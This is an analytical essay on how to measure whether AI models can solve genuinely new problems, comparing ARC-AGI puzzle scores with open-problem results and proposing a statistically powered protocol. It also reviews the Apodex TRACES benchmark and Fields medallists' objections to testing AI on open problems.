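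Epoch AI compared how each pair of AI benchmarks ranks the models that took both, leaving out benchmarks with too few models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Tests of unrelated skills therefore tend to rank models in a similar order. If ARC-AGI scores and open-problem scores correlated at 0.68, that would be about what one expects from any two benchmarks, so it would not be evidence of a shared ability to handle novelty.

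These correlations are high partly because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will show high correlations even if current models rank differently on it than on other benchmarks. The effect shows up within ARC Prize's results. The rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is 0.89 for the 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both, but 0.49 for the ten of these that scored below 11% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% and 10.1%. Two puzzle tests by the same designers can thus rank models of similar strength differently.

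The usual remedy is to ask how far two tests still agree among models of the same general capability. If r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with a general index, the correlation that remains is

remaining correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.68 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with an index of general capability. After controlling for the index, the correlation between the tests is 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11, so they have almost nothing in common beyond general capability. If each test correlates at only 0.7 with the index, the remaining correlation is 0.37, which would be worth explaining. Only five models have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and OpenProblemBench, far too few to calculate this for ARC-AGI and open problems.

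Across benchmarks, models' scores seem to differ mainly in general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component by far was general capability. The second was barely larger than the components found in random data, and the others looked like noise. The second component favoured models good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and, surprisingly, mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fitted that description, hence the title.

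Other studies disagree about the number of components. According to *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and another found one. The blog attributes this to the changing set of models and to benchmark collections that are too narrow. If a collection has few tests of novelty, the analysis can't find a separate ability to handle novelty, even if models differ in it.

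The "Claudiness" component matters here because the discoveries in the comparison are almost all in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166 on the general index, Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164. Some of Astra's advantage on the Erdős list may therefore come from strength in mathematics rather than greater skill with new problems. A list of open problems in software might have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

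### Could ARC-AGI have forecast the discoveries?

ARC Prize argues that progress in its games should carry over to real-world tasks, because both require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and saw meaningful progress towards generalization. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also mentions the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 close to its help with long-standing open problems.

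The step from Sol to Astra is the best evidence for this view. Astra gained only four points on the general index, but its ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, its share of solved problems on OpenProblemBench doubled, and it was the first of five models to resolve any of Bloom's conjectures. ARC-AGI-3 seems to have reflected a large change that barely showed in the general index, and success at open problems also rose.

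Even so, this is one pair of models from one company, and a steep benchmark curve could produce the same result. On such a benchmark, as Epoch AI notes, a small gain in intelligence can raise the score a lot. If that explains the result, Fable 5.1, which is halfway between Sol and Astra on the general index, should score roughly 27% on ARC-AGI-3. A score close to Astra's or Sol's would count against this explanation, but ARC Prize has no score for Fable 5.1.

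ARC-AGI-2 scores predict discoveries poorly. Sol and the two Fable models all scored around 90%, only a few points behind Astra, but resolved none of the problems on the Erdős list under the conditions tested. In the spring, the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have led people to underestimate what those models could discover.

People who think the two tests measure different abilities have a good explanation for these misses. ARC-AGI deliberately excludes specialised knowledge, which mathematical research relies on. Bloom told The Indian Express that a powerful technique from one field may apply in another without any human having noticed, since most mathematicians know their own subject deeply and others much less well. A model that has read widely can find such connections, as OpenAI's did for the unit distance problem. Wide reading earns no credit in the games, and familiar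 ideas can even do harm there, as when GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted the two, calling the refutation of an Erdős conjecture a piece of cake for the new models and Sol's 7.8% in the games scandalous.

Results on another set of games raise further doubt about what rising ARC-AGI-3 scores predict. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of that genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic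 trained on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Still, gains that don't fully carry over from one set of games to another seem unlikely to carry over reliably to number theory.

The evidence fits an explanation based on general capability better than it fits either of the stronger claims. Better models do better at both puzzles and open problems, which accounts for Astra's lead in every column. Knowledge and the freedom to make many attempts cause puzzle scores and discoveries to diverge, most clearly in spring 2026 and in the comparison between Kimi and DeepSeek. ARC-AGI-3 may have provided some information about the step to Astra that other benchmarks didn't, but a single case can't establish that.

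ARC-AGI-3 is also becoming less useful for testing whether puzzle scores and discoveries agree. By late November, six entries on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had scored above 96% on the games, and ten had the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. Differences of a point or two near the maximum score can't show which of these models is most likely to solve one of the problems left on Bloom's list.

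## What a rigorous measure of real-world novelty needs

ARC-AGI scores can't be used to predict which model will solve one of the problems left on Bloom's list, so finding out requires testing models on unsolved problems directly. In the essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao shows what a claim about such problems has to specify by writing the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a sentence full of blanks. Some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people can disagree about the claim just because they fill in the blanks differently, so a good measurement fills in all of them.

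### Five complaints and what would answer them

Adamczewski and Bloom sort Tao's complaints about AI discoveries into reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unrecorded human help (or "scaffolding") and contamination. They add a fifth complaint, that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems. Each complaint suggests a requirement for a rigorous measure.

To remove reporting bias, testers have to publish a result for every problem they tried and state how they handle awkward cases. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count extra attempts with Astra that a technical fault ended before there was a verdict. That's reasonable if the faults are random, but if a system tends to crash on hard problems, leaving out those attempts would make it look better than it is.

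To measure cost rigorously, researchers need to set a budget beforehand and include failures in the total. Adamczewski uses a single run to estimate results at smaller budgets by recording how much a model had spent when it solved each conjecture. For example, the share solved by $10 estimates what a $10 budget would achieve. The estimate is imperfect because the model is told its budget and may adjust its spending to fit.

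Testers can most easily rule out human help by running the system themselves with one published prompt. If people guide the system, they should publish what they typed. The choice of problem can also be a form of help. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Such news is a valuable hint because it suggests that current methods are good enough.

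To avoid contamination, a test needs problems with no solution available to the model, which may have access to more than published papers. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, said it was still unclear whether mathematicians who use such models had unknowingly supplied useful information, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. A developer should therefore state whether its training data includes users' conversations about the test problems.

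For a fair comparison, every system needs the same problems, tools and budget. Running older models on the same problems would show when an ability first appeared, which we can't learn from announcements.

### Seven further requirements

The difficulties with story collections, puzzle tests and laboratory announcements suggest several more requirements:

- Testers should draw the problems by a rule that others can repeat. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures by personal judgement, so Astra's 3% describes that list only. Adamczewski drew the smaller version of his benchmark at random from 492 conjectures, and could therefore estimate that the best models would resolve about 216 of the full set at $200 each.
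- They should register the problems, budget and scoring rules before the first run. Adamczewski and Bloom took the stricter option when the pricing mistake forced them to adjust Astra's score after the run, but another team might choose the one that flatters its system.
- They should attempt at least some problems several times, to separate reliable successes from lucky ones.
- Someone independent should verify the solutions, including those without a Lean proof.
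- Someone other than the claimant should search the literature before the run. A second search after a success is worthwhile, since the solution itself suggests what to look for.
- People should try the same problems with the same effort. Without this, nobody can tell whether a problem resisted people for decades because it was hard or because few of them worked on it.
- Experts should judge separately whether a solution contains a new idea. A checker can confirm a proof in minutes, but Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who advises OpenAI, told the Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually shows in what its proof makes possible elsewhere.

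The table shows how well five kinds of evidence meet these requirements, and an added row shows whether the problems come from real research or engineering. Each rating is based on the better examples of that kind of evidence, so a "Partly" for announcements may reflect one unusually open release.

| Requirement | Story collections | Announcements | ARC-AGI | Fixed open-problem lists | Unpublished answers |
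|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt reported | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full cost disclosed | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human help excluded or recorded | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solution out of the system's reach | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Systems compared on the same problems | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Problems drawn by a rule | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
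| Rules registered before the run | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Repeated attempts | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent verification | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent literature search | No | Partly | Not needed | Partly | Yes |
| Human baseline for the same effort | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Separate judgement of new ideas | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
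| Problems from real research or engineering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

ARC-AGI does well on procedure, but its problems are artificial, while announcements involve real problems but do poorly on procedure. The two designs on the right come closest to meeting the whole list, and their worst gaps are in how they choose problems and in the human baseline. ARC-AGI's baseline gets a "Partly" because it leaves out people who didn't finish a level. First Proof asks its contributors how long their own solutions took, which is useful but isn't a controlled comparison.

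### How many problems a comparison needs

Suppose testers want to compare a system that solves 3% of open problems with one that solves 9%. Astra solved about 3% of Bloom's list, and OpenAI's unreleased model solved about 9% of a very different set of problems in October. On a short list, the weaker system could solve as many problems as the stronger one by chance. Tests are usually designed to have a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting a real one.

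If each system gets its own random sample of problems, the number needed per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For 3% and 9%, this gives 7.84 × 0.111 / 0.0036, or about 240 problems per system. At $300 a problem, the bill is up to $72,000 for each system and $144,000 for both. Smaller differences cost far more to detect. Distinguishing 3% from 6% would take about 750 problems per system.

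Giving both systems the same problems allows a paired test, which can reduce this number. If D is the share of problems that exactly one system solves, and d is the difference between the success rates, the number of problems becomes

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

The saving depends on how much the two systems' successes overlap:

| Design | Different problems needed | Maximum cost for both systems |
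|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 480 | $144,000 |
| Same problems, successes unrelated | 250 | $150,000 |
| Same problems, stronger system solves two-thirds of what the weaker one solves | 170 | $102,000 |
| Same problems, stronger system solves everything the weaker one solves | 130 | $78,000 |

Sharing the problems nearly halves the bill at best and saves no money at worst. Even then, testers have to find and check only about half as many problems, and good open problems are scarcer than computing time. The overlap is probably large, since a better model can usually solve the problems an older one can. Testers who can't be sure of a large overlap should plan for 250.

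Bloom's 68 conjectures are too few for this purpose. Even with complete overlap, a test on them would detect the difference between 3% and 9% only about 22% of the time.

With 250 problems, a full protocol could run as follows:

1. The testers fix a dated list of several thousand open problems with formal statements, and publish the random procedure that will choose 250 of them.
2. Specialists who don't work for either developer search for existing solutions and check the formal statements, and the testers replace any problem that fails.
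3. The testers register the 250 problems, the $300 budget and the scoring rules, then run both systems once on every problem.
4. They run each system twice more on every problem it solved and on 50 randomly chosen problems it failed.
5. A proof checker verifies the solutions, specialists search the literature again, and three referees judge each surviving solution for new ideas without knowing which system wrote it.

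The literature searches matter because even a few already-solved problems can inflate a low success rate. If 3% of the 250 problems already had solutions, as in *Formal Conjectures*, that would be seven or eight problems, about as many as the weaker system would solve among the truly open ones. If it also solved all the already-solved ones, its success rate would appear to be nearly 6% instead of 3%. These problems would distort the comparison between the two systems less, because both would probably solve them.

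The first runs would cost up to $150,000. The systems should solve about 8 and 22 problems, so the repeats would cost up to $78,000 more. The total of $228,000 is close to what Adamczewski and Bloom spent on all their attempts with a single model. The testers should take the main success rates from the first attempts and use only the repeats to measure each system's reliability, because the first results determined which problems they repeated.

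Running every problem three times would triple the cost and might add little precision. For a system with an average success rate of 9%, the extra runs would cut the variance of the measured rate by two-thirds if every problem were equally hard. If the system instead had a 90% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the others, they would cut it by only about 7%. Astra's results look more like the second case, so the money would usually be better spent on new problems.

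The human baseline would be the hardest part to arrange. Giving a mathematician one week on each of 250 problems would take almost five years. Fifty problems would take about a year, but at a 3% success rate the mathematician would be expected to solve only one or two, too few for a useful estimate of the rate. Testers would also have to decide what counts as equal effort for a person and an AI. An AI attempt can run for 72 hours, while $300 buys only a few hours of a specialist's time.

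### When the answer takes years to check

This protocol depends on a fast and reliable checker. Mathematics has software that checks formal proofs, and translating existing proofs into a form it can read is becoming much easier. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human labour, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic says Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, based on an existing human proof, in 11 days. Medicine has no equivalent checker, because no program can confirm that a new drug will help patients.

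Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, describe a company's attempt to collect real problems from other fields. Ten researchers at Apodex spent two months surveying 561 industries in 16 sectors. They picked ten fields, including genomic medicine, chip design and energy forecasting, and assembled a registry of 423 problems. To enter the registry, a problem needed:

- a concrete objective and a defined output;
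- a breakdown into substantial intermediate tasks;
- a measurable standard for checking the result;
- at least one example that a system could run;
- an identifiable source of data, evidence or experimental feedback;
- a way to get from the system's attempt to an outcome that outsiders could check;
- a consequential impact and an identifiable user, customer or beneficiary.

The team rejected problems whose success came down to unstructured expert judgement. It then selected 20 problems for its first benchmark, named TRACES.

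These rules make problems testable by excluding much of what researchers do. Wang and colleagues argue that a problem nobody would invest in solving is more likely to be an academic exercise, and most of Erdős's problems would probably fail that test. A success rate on the registry would therefore reflect performance on problems that are commercially or socially valuable and relatively easy to check. The 20 released problems may not represent the other 403, since the team chose them partly for their value and suitability for long investigations.

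The benchmark deals with slow verification partly through retrospective tasks, in which the testers know the outcome but hide it from the system. For example, a system may have to predict which existing drugs worked against a different disease. Apodex reports that access to purpose-built biomedical tools and data raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on these tasks by 7.6 points. But hiding the outcome from the test environment doesn't remove it from a model's training data, so a good prediction about an old clinical trial may be partly recall.

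In the prospective tasks, which Apodex calls discovery challenges, nobody knows the full answer when the test starts. The first challenge starts from genes that a laboratory screen found to help or harm the survival of neurons in a model of Parkinson's disease. The system has to rank existing compounds by how likely they are to help, state its confidence and explain how the top candidates might work, citing a real source for each claim. It can also earn credit for recognising that the evidence doesn't support a firm answer.

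Apodex fixes the scoring rules in advance and keeps some comparison data sealed until the submissions are final. It compares the system's ranking with a random ranking, one from a conventional method and the laboratory partner's preliminary ranking. The best candidates later go into a survival experiment whose result doesn't exist yet. This design resembles a registered scientific study and guards well against contamination and selective reporting. Its drawback is that the definitive result may take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

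Wang and colleagues therefore also score the investigation itself. Judges who know neither the outcome nor the system's identity examine how the system used tools, corrected errors, considered alternatives, kept its reasoning consistent, supported its claims and recognised their limits. These scores are available immediately, but a careful investigation can still reach a wrong answer. Before relying on them, testers would have to show that systems with high process scores go on to make more discoveries. Apodex also tests its own systems on its own benchmark, so its report that they beat the published state of the art by 7% in designing a virus shell for gene therapy needs independent confirmation.

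### What a better protocol would still miss

Problems drop out of the test once they are solved, so the protocol would use up problems quickly. At the rate Bloom's list shrank, a sample of 250 would lose more than 60 problems in about two months. With a large starting list, testers could draw a new random sample for each round.

The protocol also starts from questions that people have already asked, so, like Bloom's benchmark, it gives no credit for finding good ones. Apodex's problems come with an objective and a success criterion, so people have already found the questions for the system. Experts could compare questions from AI systems and mathematicians without knowing who wrote them. Their ratings would still be opinions, and finding out whether a question opened up a new subject would take years.

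Laboratories also control the records of their own attempts. A laboratory could publish an encrypted list of problems before a run and reveal it afterwards, as First Proof did with its answers. This would stop it from changing the list after seeing the results, but it could still have run the model on those problems in private beforehand. Someone outside the laboratory has to run the model or have access to its complete logs.

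Companies have been slow to allow this kind of scrutiny. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal. The Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October felt that the laboratories weren't keeping their promises of greater openness.

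### The Fields medallists' objection

Some mathematicians object to testing AI on open problems even when the test is well designed. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it this year (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). They included Tao, who had long been optimistic about AI (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed.

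According to El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos*, the medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to indicate interesting new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving problems was therefore a sign of understanding. If companies mass-produce solutions, they may get them without the understanding, and this could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter. The medallists also say that rushed announcements leave no time to explain the methods properly or credit earlier work, though they accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study.

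Tao gave a fuller account of the harm in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses that guide explorers, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution. If a machine reaches the solution too early, people may stop exploring. In his essay, he links this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This is also a problem for measurement, because a famous solution is weaker evidence of a new idea when companies run their models on thousands of problems to find such a solution.

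On 29 September, OpenAI's mathematical advisers said they didn't endorse testing closed models on hard mathematical problems. They fear a two-tier system in which laboratories with private models get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. It included summaries of reasoning and promised to pay for conferences about the results, but neither addresses the advisers' main point.

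PJ Media's *Rage Against the Machine* (2026), a partisan column, gives a blunter reply. It attacks a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, but its argument also applies to the medallists' letter. The columnist argues that taxpayers fund mathematics for the knowledge it produces and shouldn't care whether a professor or ChatGPT finds the answer. Mathematicians have often justified their funding by its benefits to society. But Tao's essay argues convincingly that many applications become possible only after people have fully absorbed the underlying theory. A correct proof that nobody understands may therefore be of little use to taxpayers.

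Adamczewski and Bloom give a better reason for testing on open problems, which is that success on them directly measures whether AI can advance a field. Puzzles and unpublished answers provide only indirect evidence of that. Bloom has also written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, so the project has produced some understanding as well as a score.

The objection applies much more to mass production than to measurement. If two systems solved 3% and 9% of 250 randomly chosen problems, they would settle at most about 30 between them, whereas OpenAI's October release covered 372 families of results. The smaller test would also give a more trustworthy success rate. Testers could reduce the harm further by leaving out problems that students are working on for their theses, or by using only problems that mathematicians volunteer. First Proof avoids most of the harm because a person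 has already solved each of its problems.

The advisers' concern about closed models is harder to address. Testing only public models would satisfy it but exclude the laboratories' most capable systems, which made most of this year's announced discoveries.
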